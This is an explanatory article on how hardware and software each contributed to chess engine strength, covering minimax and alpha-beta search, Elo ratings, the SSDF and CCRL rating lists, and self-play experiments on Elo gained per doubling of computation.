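# Hardware and software in the progress of chess engines

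## How chess engines work and how their strength is measured

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, as distinct from the computer it runs on. The first engines to play complete games, in the late 1950s, were about as good as a novice. In 1997 Deep Blue, a machine IBM built to play chess, won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The free engine Stockfish is now stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers, according to its developers' release notes for Stockfish 18.

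Over those seven decades, computers became many millions of times faster, and programmers learned to do far more with each second of computing. Chess is a good field for studying how much each of these changes raised playing strength, because the rules have stayed fixed and engines from different decades can still play each other.

### Looking ahead

Most chess engines follow a design that Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A search tries out sequences of moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions at the ends of those sequences without looking further ahead. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, credits Alan Turing with the same design and notes that Deep Blue still used it.

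Shannon's sample evaluation function gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The king is worth 200 points, so checkmate outweighs any material gain. Shannon described the smaller coefficients as rough estimates, and programmers spent decades finding better ones. Stockfish used a formula of this sort until version 16.1, which removed the last of it and scores positions entirely with NNUE, a small neural network that an ordinary processor can update with little computation after each move.

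A score of this kind is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the count shows White a queen ahead, but only until Black's next move. Engines therefore keep searching captures and other forcing moves past the nominal end of a line until the position is quiet. This is called quiescence search.

Shannon illustrated the search with a small tree. White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. High scores favor White, so Black picks the reply with the lowest score, and each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. These minimums are +1, −7 and −6, and White picks the move with the highest, +1. This alternation of lowest and highest is the minimax rule, and it works the same way at any depth.

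A full search quickly becomes too slow as it looks further ahead. Programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. If every position has b legal moves, a search of d plies ends in b^d final positions. The number b is called the branching factor, and *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts it at about 35 for chess. Shannon used 30 and calculated that searching three moves by each side, or six plies, would take about a billion evaluations. At one evaluation per microsecond, which Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move. Searching one further move by each side would multiply the work by about a thousand and take more than eleven days.

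### Alpha-beta search

Much of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the engine has finished with White's first move in Shannon's tree and found it to be worth +1. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it tries scores −7. The second move is now worth −7 at most, whatever the other two replies score. The first move is already better, so the engine can skip those two replies. If the reply worth −6 comes first under the third move, the engine can skip the other two replies there as well. It then makes five evaluations instead of nine and chooses the same move.

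In a deeper tree, both players have earlier alternatives to fall back on, so the search tracks two scores. Alpha is the minimum score White can already guarantee, and beta is the maximum score Black can already limit White to. A line that scores outside this range cannot change the result, so the search can skip it. Marsland dates knowledge of this pruning to 1958, with earlier roots in John McCarthy's group at MIT.

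Everything depends on the order in which the engine tries the moves. With the refuting replies last, it might have had to look at all nine positions. With the best move first at every point, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975, alpha-beta search visits

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For Shannon's tree that is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For large trees it grows roughly as b^(d/2). The table works the formula for b = 40, the value used on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha-Beta* page.

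| Depth in plies | Final positions, plain minimax | Final positions, ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 79 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 1,639 |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 3,199 |
| 5 | 102,400,000 | 65,599 |
| 6 | 4,096,000,000 | 127,999 |
| 7 | 163,840,000,000 | 2,623,999 |
| 8 | 6,553,600,000,000 | 5,119,999 |

Under plain minimax, each extra ply multiplies the work by 40. Under ideal alpha-beta, the factor alternates between about 20 and about 2. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) explains why. At one level the engine needs only one good reply to refute a line, but at the next it has to check every move to be sure that none escapes the refutation. The average factor is the square root of 40, or about 6.3, so ideal alpha-beta reaches twice the depth of plain minimax for the same number of final positions.

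An engine has to search to find the best move, so it can only estimate in advance which move to try first. It does this mostly by searching to one ply, then two, then three, and starting each round with the moves that did best in the round before. Plaat and colleagues measured how accurate these estimates were in three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions with a deep search beneath them where a refutation existed, the first move tried was a refutation more than 90 to 95 percent of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, the figure fell to about 90 percent for chess and checkers and 75 percent for Othello. Good engines were therefore already fairly close to the Knuth-Moore ideal by 1994. Plaat and colleagues added that this ideal is not the true minimum for a real game, because a different refuting move sometimes leads to a much smaller tree.

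To shrink the search much further, engines had to give up the guarantee of finding the same answer as minimax. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* estimates that the tree grows about sixfold per ply with good move ordering alone, but less than twofold in engines that search less promising moves less deeply. These shallower searches sometimes miss something.

The benefit of a faster computer depends on the program running on it. With 35 moves per position, a computer that is a thousand times faster lets plain minimax search about two plies deeper and ideal alpha-beta about four. An engine whose tree only doubles with each ply can search ten plies deeper, although each of those plies is worth less because the search examines fewer of the possible moves.

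### The Elo scale

Competitive chess had a measure of strength before it had strong engines. A win counts one point and a draw half a point, and the Elo system turns the difference D between two players' ratings into the share of the points that the higher-rated player should score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a rating gap of 70 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−70/400)), or about 0.60 per game. The expected score rises to about 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and 0.91 for a gap of 400. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should therefore collect about 60, 76 and 91 game points, respectively.

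Larger rating gaps are hard to measure directly. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first version of Stockfish a rating of about 2747 and Stockfish 18 a rating of 3692. By the formula, the old version should score less than half a point in a hundred games against the new one. Such a match can barely distinguish a gap of 900 points from one of 1,100, so testers usually link such distant engines through a chain of closer opponents.

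Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every player on a list would not change the results it predicts, so a rating of 2800 among engines need not indicate the same strength as 2800 among humans, and separate lists drift apart over time. On the human scale, Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster; Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014. Few games connect that scale to the engines' own. Regan puts the number of notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in the low hundreds over about forty years.

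Luck can strongly affect the result of a short match. Between equal players, the standard error of a hundred-game match is up to 5 percentage points, or about 35 Elo. For a six-game match, the length of Deep Blue's contest with Kasparov, it can be as much as 140 Elo. Engine testers reduce this error by running far more games than any human could play. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), the test record for the build that became Stockfish 19, describes a routine of playing 20,000 games against Stockfish 14, which lowers the standard error to around 2.5 Elo when the score is nearly even.

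Draws cause a different problem, which playing more games does not solve. Regan points out that if an engine can draw a fixed share of its games against any opponent, there is a limit to how far above it any opponent can be rated. If it can always draw half, it scores at least 25 percent, so no opponent can be rated more than about 190 points above it. Elo gains may therefore shrink as play approaches perfection, even if the programming behind them is as good as ever. A 50-point gap predicts the same results between two modern engines as between two engines from 1980, but it may not represent the same amount of progress.

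### Hardware and software

Hardware means the speed and number of processors, the memory and any chips designed for chess. Software means the search, the evaluation function and how efficiently the code uses the processor.

The usual measure of search speed is nodes per second, a node being one position visited during the search. Stockfish 17.1 includes a command that measures a computer's speed in this unit. The figure compares hardware alone only when each computer runs the same engine, because a more elaborate evaluation function takes longer and leaves time for fewer nodes. An engine that visits fewer nodes per second can easily be the better one. On the fastest computers, Stockfish 18 visits more than 500 million positions a second, fast enough to complete Shannon's billion evaluations in under two seconds.

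Better software can also speed up analysis. Stockfish's developers state that someone upgrading from version 14 to version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. Researchers call this kind of figure a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more computation the older engine would need to match the newer one. Unlike Elo points, it measures improvements in programs and computers in the same unit.

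Some advances cannot be credited to hardware or software alone. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so engines keep a table of results to avoid repeating work. For a chess program searching nine plies, Plaat and colleagues found that recognising these repeats cut the minimal tree to a quarter of its size. The table is a software technique, but it needs memory. Bitboards, which represent the squares occupied by each kind of piece as a single 64-bit number, also depend on hardware. According to Regan, programmers had discussed them since the late 1950s, but they clearly prevailed over other methods only when processors began to handle 64 bits at once. The developers of Stockfish 18 likewise rewrote parts of the engine to suit the instructions of modern processors.

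Special chips also blur the line between hardware and software. Shannon imagined a computer with a "chess organ" in place of its arithmetic unit but set the idea aside as too expensive. The designers of the leading machines of the 1980s and 1990s later put board operations directly into circuits, and a circuit that generates chess moves is both an algorithm and hardware. Computing done before a game starts blurs the line too. Stockfish's developers can now train its neural network on more than 100 billion positions scored by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Users download the trained network as software, but nobody could have produced it on the computers of 1990.

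### From Bernstein's program to Stockfish 19

This timeline's results for the machines from Belle to Hydra come from Regan. The rating gains for 2026 are upper figures from the developers' own tests, reported in the notes to Stockfish 19 and its predecessor.

| Year | Engine | Computer | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | IBM 704 mainframe | Plays complete games, considering only seven moves in each position and without alpha-beta |
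| Early 1980s | Belle | Purpose-built chess machine | Earns a provisional rating above 2200 |
| Early 1980s | Cray Blitz | Cray supercomputer | Also passes 2200 |
| 1988 | HiTech | Parallel chess hardware | First machine recognised as passing 2400 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Special chess chips | First to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in regulation play |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | IBM supercomputer with chess chips | Beats Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 |
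| 2005 | Hydra | Purpose-built chess machine | Beats the grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5 to 0.5 |
| 2008 | Stockfish | Ordinary computers | First release |
| 2020 | Stockfish | Ordinary computers | Adopts NNUE |
| January 2026 | Stockfish 18 | Ordinary computers | Up to 46 Elo above version 17 |
| September 2026 | Stockfish 19 | Ordinary computers | Up to 44 Elo above version 18 |

Computers and programs both improved between most of these dates, so the list of results does not show how much each contributed. Estimating their separate contributions requires considering two hypothetical cases, one in which programs stay as they were in 1957 while computers keep getting faster, and one in which computers stay the same and only the programs improve. The gain in strength in each case is what that factor would have produced alone, and the two gains need not add up to the total rise.

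## What rating lists show about engines of different eras

A rating list gives each engine an Elo rating calculated from thousands of games between engines. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF in Swedish) kept the oldest major list, from 1984 until the end of 2023. Two other volunteer groups, CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists) and CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament), began theirs in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*.

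The lists differ most in how they handle hardware. SSDF moved to faster computers every few years, so improvements in both hardware and software raised its ratings. CCRL and CEGT aim to give every engine the computation it would get on one reference computer, so their ratings mostly reflect the software.

### How testers compile the lists

SSDF's members played the games at home on their own computers, and the association refused results from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. A normal match had 20 games, with two hours for each side's first 40 moves. Testers tried to give each engine varied opponents, including old ones, because programmers often prepared opening moves against the current competition. SSDF used Elo's formula to calculate each engine's rating from its score and its opponents' average rating.

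Engines on the Swedish SSDF list generally used their own opening books, which are collections of stored opening moves. They could also calculate during the opponent's turn. An SSDF rating therefore measures the program, book and computer together.

CCRL's testers replace each engine's own opening book with general books of up to 12 moves, and they switch off thinking on the opponent's time. The reference computer is an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, explains that testers measure their own machines by running Stockfish 10 and adjust the time limits to match. On a machine twice as fast as the reference, each engine gets half the time. Schüle (2025), in *CEGT*, reports that CEGT also adapts most of its games to a benchmark and that its list for games at 40 moves in 20 minutes was based on 1.9 million games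 by January 2025.

This holds hardware only approximately constant. Stockfish 10 predates Stockfish's neural network, so its speed on a computer is a poor guide to how fast that computer runs an engine with a network. Such an engine may get somewhat more computation on a new machine than it would on the reference computer. CCRL also rates some engines separately on one, four or eight processors, and programs can be compared fairly only when their entries use the same number.

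The Swedish SSDF list shows how strong an engine someone could run at home in a given year. CCRL and CEGT show how much better one program is than another with equal computation. Neither kind of list isolates the effect of hardware, except where testers rated the same program on two computers, as SSDF did fairly often.

### Anchoring to human ratings

SSDF set the overall level of its ratings using several hundred tournament games between computers and Swedish players, so that a computer rated 2000 should score like a Swedish player rated 2000. SSDF estimated that American ratings ran about 150 points higher than Swedish ones.

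The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records corrections that lowered the whole rating list every year from 1985 to 1989, by about 180 points in total, and by another 100 points in 2000 because the top engines were rated too high compared with humans. These cuts don't change the gaps between engines on the same list, but they can create a false gain or loss when lists from different years are combined. For example, the leaders at the end of 1999 and 2000 ran on the same type of computer and have ratings of 2594 and 2607 in the usual year-by-year table. The gain was 13 points if both ratings are on the lowered scale, but 113 if the 1999 rating is on the old one.

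By the mid-1990s, SSDF already found it hard to arrange meaningful games against humans. Ratings far above the human range come only from games between engines, and they vary from list to list. In Banks's update of September 2026, Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on CCRL's list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and 3829 on its list for Chess324, another shuffled variant.

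Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processors, led CCRL's blitz list for standard chess in May with a rating of 3792 (CCRL, 2026). CCRL was only starting to test Stockfish 19 in September.

### The Swedish leaders from 1984 to 2023

The table shows selected year-end leaders of the SSDF list. The last entry comes from the final list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023).

| Year | Leading engine | Computer | Rating |
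|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 |
| 1988 | Mephisto MM 4 | 6502, 16 MHz | 1993 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 486, 50–66 MHz | 2235 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | Pentium, 200 MHz | 2418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2709 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3238 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3366 |
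| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | Ryzen 1800X, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 3406 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | Ryzen 1800X, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 3578 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 |

The top rating rose by 1,955 points in 39 years, or about 50 a year. Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), which runs a large neural network on a graphics card, finished 4 points ahead of Stockfish 16. That lead is far smaller than the margin of error of about 50 points on Stockfish's rating, so the list does not show which was stronger.

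SSDF's top engines ran on the same type of computer for years at a time, so the rating gains within those periods came from software alone. The top rating rose 226 points in six years on the Athlon, 128 in eight years on the Q6600, and 172 in four years on the Ryzen. These gains account for 526 of the 869 points added between 2001 and 2021. The other 343 came in the two years when SSDF changed computers, 303 of them in 2008.

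### The jump of 2008

At the end of 2007, Rybka 2.3.1 led the SSDF rating list on a single-processor Athlon. A year later its successor, Rybka 3, led by a far larger margin than at any earlier change of leader. According to ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* (2008), SSDF had been criticized for testing on substandard computers and had moved to Q6600 machines with four processor cores, twice the clock speed and a 64-bit operating system. Rybka 3 joined the list at the same time.

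*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compares rating lists to try to separate the effects of the new computer and the new program on the Swedish list. CCRL and CEGT had not changed their hardware, but their lists also showed a large jump when Rybka 3 appeared, so the new program must have contributed. The Swedish jump was larger by roughly 120 points, which was also the average gain among programs on that list. The new computer therefore accounts for about 120 points of the Swedish jump and the new program for about 180.

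SSDF then tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon. It earned 3066 points, 141 more than Rybka 2.3.1 on the same computer and 161 fewer than on the Q6600. By this measure, hardware contributed slightly more than software, but the Athlon rating was based on 190 games and had a margin of error of about 50 points. Karlsson (2010), in *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09*, gives figures updated after more games, in which the program contributed 164 points and the computer 129.

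Karlsson's list also has other engines on both computers. Some of those on the Q6600 are "Deep" versions, which can use several processors.

| Engine | Athlon | Q6600 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 | 3084 | 3213 | 129 |
| Naum 4 | 2992 | 3142 | 150 |
| Shredder 12 | 2980 | 3117 | 137 |
| Fritz 12 | 2939 | 3110 | 171 |
| Shredder 11 | 2899 | 3029 | 130 |
| Junior 10.1 | 2857 | 2975 | 118 |

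The average difference is 139 points, close to Grace's 120. The gain from the new program is less certain, with estimates for Rybka 3 running from about 80 to 180 points depending on the list and the method. In November 2008, Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, put it only about 80 points above the previous version in long games, on a list for four-processor machines. The *CCRL update (26th September 2008)* (2008) reported that it led rival engines by 200 points at Fischer random chess, which does not measure its improvement on the older Rybka.

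The change of computer in 2017 had a much smaller effect. In the December 2019 list, SSDF (2019) rated Stockfish 9 only 37 points higher on the Ryzen than on the Q6600. The gain was 19 points for Stockfish 8 and 13 for Komodo 12.3. Adding these gains to the 129 to 161 points for Rybka 3 in 2008 suggests that new computers added roughly 140 to 200 points between 2001 and 2021. Software would then account for more than three-quarters of the 869-point rise, counting better opening books and better use of several processors as software. The estimate depends on which engines SSDF happened to test on both computers.

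### A test for sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the pace of technological change, used the Swedish list in *Historic trends in chess AI* to look for discontinuities, meaning advances that put a technology years ahead of its previous trend. The project took the year-end leaders from a secondary source it had not verified, assumed that Elo rises in a straight line, and measured each jump in years of normal progress.

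Between 1984 and 2018, the top engine's rating never jumped ahead of its earlier trend by ten years' worth of progress or more. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years. A rough calculation gives a similar result. The top rating had risen by about 57 points a year up to 2007, which put the trend at about 2992 for 2008. The actual rating was 3238, which is 246 points higher, or a little over four years of progress.

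Part of this jump comes from SSDF's timetable. Computers improved every year between 2001 and 2008, but the top programs on its list stayed on the Athlon, so seven years of hardware progress entered the record at once. Over the next five years the top rating rose only 3 points, to 3241 at the end of 2013, which was below the pre-2008 trend. The result is good evidence that the strength of home chess systems rose fairly steadily. It is weaker evidence about software, because the trend also includes hardware gains, which could hide a sudden advance in programs.

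### What distorts comparisons across eras

SSDF considered matches between engines more than 400 points apart meaningless, so it compared distant engines on its list only through their results against engines rated between them. On Karlsson's list, the R30, an older dedicated chess computer, has 2269 points and faced opponents averaging 2142, while Deep Rybka 3 has 3213 and faced opponents averaging 2969. The 944-point gap between them therefore depends on results along a chain of other engines. If a chain has ten independent links, each with a standard error of 15 points, the whole chain has a standard error of about 47 points.

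More games reduce that error but not a bias in the same direction at every link. Elo's formula assumes that rating gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should score against C as if 300 points ahead. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, tested this with three strength settings of Stockfish. Direct matches put the settings in the expected order, but the gaps did not form a consistent Elo scale. SSDF noticed something similar in the 1990s, when the gap between the top and bottom of its list shrank as games accumulated. It suspected a flaw in the Elo system but did not know the cause.

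The rating gap between two engines can depend even on the software used to calculate it. Kaufman (2013) pointed out in *The grand unified rating list 2013-05-12* that Komodo was 34 points behind Houdini 3 on a list calculated with Bayeselo but only 3 points behind on the companion list calculated with Ordo.

Draws have a larger effect on rating gaps among the strongest engines. Suppose the better of two engines wins nine out of every ten decisive games. If 30 percent of games are draws, it scores 78 percent and leads by 220 Elo. If 90 percent are draws, it scores 54 percent and leads by only 28 Elo. Draws become more common as play improves. In the experiments of Flick and colleagues, Stockfish drew 1.1 percent of its games against itself at the weakest setting and 16.2 percent at the strongest, which was still far below its full strength.

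This compression probably helps explain why the Ryzen added so little. Based on cores and clock speed alone, the 2008 upgrade multiplied computing power by eight and the 2017 upgrade by three. At the 2008 rate, a threefold increase would have added about 75 points, at least twice what SSDF measured for the three engines. Faster computers may also have helped less because the engines were already searching deeply, but this effect can't be distinguished from compression using the ratings.

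Testers can widen the gaps again by choosing different openings. In *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, Banks (2024) defended the balanced openings of CCRL and CEGT but acknowledged that they produce many draws and compress ratings. Some other lists start from positions that strongly favor one side, and each engine plays both sides. If two engines always draw from balanced positions, the measured gap between them is zero. From a lopsided position, the better of the same two engines might win with the favored side and draw with the other. It would then score 75 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo.

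Matches between versions of one engine also tend to exaggerate progress. The two versions share most of their evaluation function and make many of the same mistakes, which cancel out, so the improvement decides a large share of the games that have a winner. Against an unrelated engine, other differences decide many games, and the same improvement changes fewer results. On Karlsson's list, for example, Hiarcs 13.1 was 88 points above Deep Hiarcs 12 overall, but it won their direct match 29.5 to 12.5, which corresponds to 149 points. With a standard error of about 50 points, 42 games are too few to prove the effect. Still, gains that developers measure in self-play, such as those for Stockfish 18 and 19, should not be added to ratings from a list with mixed opponents.

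Looking only at the leader adds a smaller bias, because an engine is more likely to reach first place when its early results have been lucky. Lc0 0.29.0 had 3610 points after 297 games in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) and 3586 after 600. Deep Rybka 3 fell from 3238 to 3213 between 2008 and September 2010. When SSDF studied 28 new programs in 1994, half had gained points since their first listing and half had lost them, but most of those that lost points had started with high ratings. SSDF attributed this to chance, and selecting the top of a list would also produce this pattern.

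### Causes that a list cannot separate

In 1993 about half of the members who tested PC programs for the Swedish list had a 33 MHz processor, and half had a faster one. SSDF gave the faster machines to the programs it expected to be strongest. Hiarcs 2.0 had just won a world championship in Munich, but it ran at 33 MHz, where it earned 2208 points. SSDF estimated that it would have reached 2250 at most on the faster machines. The gap between its rating and those of rivals on faster machines therefore reflects hardware as well as program quality.

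Even the unusually complete record of 2008 has a gap. Karlsson's list has the new Rybka on both computers but the old one, Rybka 2.3.1, only on the Athlon. The 164-point software gain was therefore measured on the slower computer, and the 129-point hardware gain was measured with the new program. If Rybka 2.3.1 had gained only 100 points from the Q6600, the software gain on that machine would have been 193 points. The total would still be 293, but the split between hardware and software would depend on which change came first. Other engines gained from 118 to 171 points from the same upgrade, so a 29-point difference between two versions of Rybka is plausible.

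A fixed-hardware list is similarly limited because it compares engines at only one speed. An engine from the 1990s running at the speed of an i7-4770K gets far more computation than its programmer could have planned for. CCRL measures the gap between old and modern engines at its own reference speed and time limits, but the gap could be quite different at the speed of 1995, since a modern engine might lose much of its advantage on a 486. A new version's higher rating could also come from better search, better evaluation or more efficient code. Separating these requires experiments that change one at a time, and the simplest is to give the same program more or less time.

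## Running one program at different speeds

When a program plays a copy of itself, both sides have the same evaluation function and search method. If one copy gets more computation, any difference in the results comes from that or from luck. Testers can give one copy a greater search depth, more nodes per move or more thinking time. Doubling the time has the same effect as doubling the processor's speed, so these matches measure how much a given program gains from faster hardware.

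### Thompson's experiments with Belle

In 1978 the computer scientist Monty Newborn compared the number of nodes that different chess programs searched in three minutes with their strength in tournaments. He suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 Elo. But the faster programs may also have been better written, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, one of Belle's two designers, removed this problem by matching Belle against itself. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarizes the two experiments. In the first, published in 1982, each match paired two versions that searched one ply apart, at depths from 3 to 8 plies. Over five matches of 20 games each, the average gain was 246 Elo per ply. For the second, published in 1983, Thompson and Joe Condon played every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other,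 again over 20 games. The average gain in those 300 games was 217 Elo per ply. The gain was roughly constant up to a rating of about 2000 and smaller above it.

These matches were too short to measure the gain at any single depth. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, which corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo. The standard error of such a score is up to 9 percentage points, so gaps of 160 or 360 Elo would also fit the result fairly well. The averages are more reliable, and several later experiments found similar ones.

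Elo per doubling is Elo per ply divided by the number of doublings in computation that each extra ply requires. If each extra ply multiplies the computation by b, that number is log₂ b. Belle examined every legal move, so each extra ply required about six times the computation, or 2.58 doublings. A gain of 200 Elo per ply is then 200/2.58, or about 77 Elo per doubling. Thompson's two averages convert to 95 and 84 Elo per doubling. Condon and Thompson used a factor of 5.5, which converts Newborn's 100 Elo per doubling to about 250 per ply. They found that this rate held at 4 to 6 plies but that ratings grew more slowly at greater depths.

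Chess programmers often quote a lower figure of 50 to 70 Elo per doubling. The forum thread *Elo versus speed* traces it to a 1991 book by Newborn and David Levy.

### Enough games to see the decline

Between 1988 and 1997, other researchers ran self-play experiments with six more programs. Those who varied the depth found average gains of 195 to 232 Elo per ply, but they played only 16 to 80 games per match. Some saw slight signs of diminishing returns, where each extra ply adds less than the one before, and others saw none. Heinz calculated that at least 1,000 games per match were needed to settle the question.

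Heinz then ran seven matches of that size with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Each had between 1,050 and 3,000 games, and the stronger side always searched one ply deeper.

| Depths in plies | Wins for deeper side | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
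| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by almost half, and Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that it was smaller at the deeper end of the range. The side searching deeper won fewer games and drew more, but it hardly lost more often.

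These figures are not directly comparable with Belle's, because a ply no longer meant the same thing. Fritz 6 extended some lines beyond its nominal depth and cut others short, so an extra ply did not require the sixfold increase in computation that Belle needed. The difference from Belle is even greater in Stockfish. The Stockfish project's wiki page *Useful data* lists how many nodes each version needs to reach a given depth from the starting position. Stockfish 18 needs about 780,000 nodes for a depth of 20 and 8 million for a depth of 30, an increase of only 26 percent per ply. Doubling the speed therefore adds about three plies.

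Two programs can do very different amounts of searching to reach the same depth. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, the older engine ProDeo scored 92 percent against Stockfish 8 when both searched 4 plies, but only 30 percent at 12 plies. Stockfish reaches low depths with very little work because it skips much of the search tree. Nodes and time are therefore better measures of computation than depth.

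### Gains per doubling in modern engines

*Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, by Kai Laskos, measures how much Houdini 3, a leading engine of the early 2010s, gained from doubling the nodes it searched. Laskos ran matches between two copies of the engine, one searching twice as many nodes per move as the other. The series began with 4,000 nodes against 2,000 and eventually reached 16 million against 8 million. The early matches had 5,000 games each and the last ones 1,000.

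The table shows seven of the thirteen matches. The last column gives the gap calculated from wins and losses alone, as 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses).

| Nodes per move | Draws | Elo gain | Elo gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 18% | 280 | 399 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 27% | 208 | 329 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 43% | 136 | 268 |
| 1 to 2 million | 57% | 93 | 247 |
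| 2 to 4 million | 61% | 79 | 223 |
| 8 to 16 million | 67% | 68 | 234 |

The thirteen gains add up to 2,066 Elo for about 8,000 times as much computation. That averages 159 Elo per doubling, but the gain varies across the range. Stockfish 8 showed a similar decline when an experimenter slowed it to the speeds of old computers.

The *Useful data* page has figures for Stockfish at the time limits its developers use for testing. When each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, a 1 percent speed-up adds about 2.1 Elo. At 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, it adds about 1.4. These rates correspond to about 146 and 100 Elo per doubling, although the developers recommend using the rates only for speed-ups below about 5 percent. In a separate test, multiplying the 60-second limit by eight added 218 Elo, an average of 73 for each of the three doublings.

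Stockfish 9 shows the same pattern on rebel13.nl. Doubling its time added 109 Elo at 40 moves in 15 seconds, 66 at 40 moves in two minutes and 45 at 40 moves in 20 minutes. The last figure comes from only 100 games and has a standard error of about 20 Elo, so it does not show whether the gain kept shrinking beyond a few minutes.

### Why each doubling adds less

One possible reason is that as the search gets deeper, each extra ply changes the program's move less often. Newborn tested this in 1985 by having Belle search 447 positions from real games to 11 plies and recording when its chosen move changed. If the new move is usually better than the old one, a ply that changes more moves should add more strength. Heinz reports that the results closely matched Thompson's self-play ratings.

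Later experiments at greater depths weaken this explanation. Robert Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From 9 plies on, each extra ply changed the preferred move in about 15 to 17 percent of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz's program, DarkThought, was still changing about 15 percent of its moves at 16 plies. Yet the value of a ply for Fritz 6 fell from 118 to 84 Elo between depths of 8 and 12. Although the programs are different, the comparison suggests that deeper searches change the move about as often but gain less from each change. In many positions several moves are good enough to draw, and replacing one of them with a slightly better one may not change the result.

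The number of mistakes left to exploit matters too. Andreas Junghanns and colleagues argued in 1997 that the programs of the time made so many errors, over such long games, that the deeper searcher nearly always got chances to win. This would have hidden any diminishing returns at the depths programs could then reach. Heinz doubted that their evidence was strong enough. The later results for Fritz are consistent with the argument but do not prove it.

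The gains from more time would end at perfect play, because an engine that makes no mistakes cannot improve its moves. Laskos fitted a curve to the Houdini results and added up the gains it predicted for all further doublings. They came to about 1,640 Elo beyond Houdini's level in CCRL's long games, so perfect play would have a CCRL rating of about 4810.

This estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Another forum member, using Laskos's simpler rule of thumb, got between 4540 and 4590. In *Doubling of time control* (2016), Laskos extrapolated from self-play by a different engine, Komodo, and estimated that doubling the time would stop helping at a CCRL rating of only 3700 to 3800, where every game would be drawn. A program that always draws against its copy may still be imperfect, because both copies may overlook the same winning chances. The extrapolations are better evidence of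 where self-play results flatten than of how strong perfect play would be.

### How much of the decline comes from the Elo scale

In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair doubled the nodes searched by the engine Gaviota to test how much draws compress these gains. The gain from a doubling fell from 194 Elo at 2,000 nodes to 124 at 128,000. With draws left out, it fell only from 265 to 245, so most of the decline came from the growing number of draws.

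This is true for only part of Houdini's range. Up to 256,000 nodes, the gain per doubling fell by 167 Elo with draws counted and by 148 without them, so extra computation really was helping less. From there to 16 million nodes, the gain with draws counted halved again, from 136 to 68, while the gain without them fell from 268 to 234, a drop that could be due to chance.

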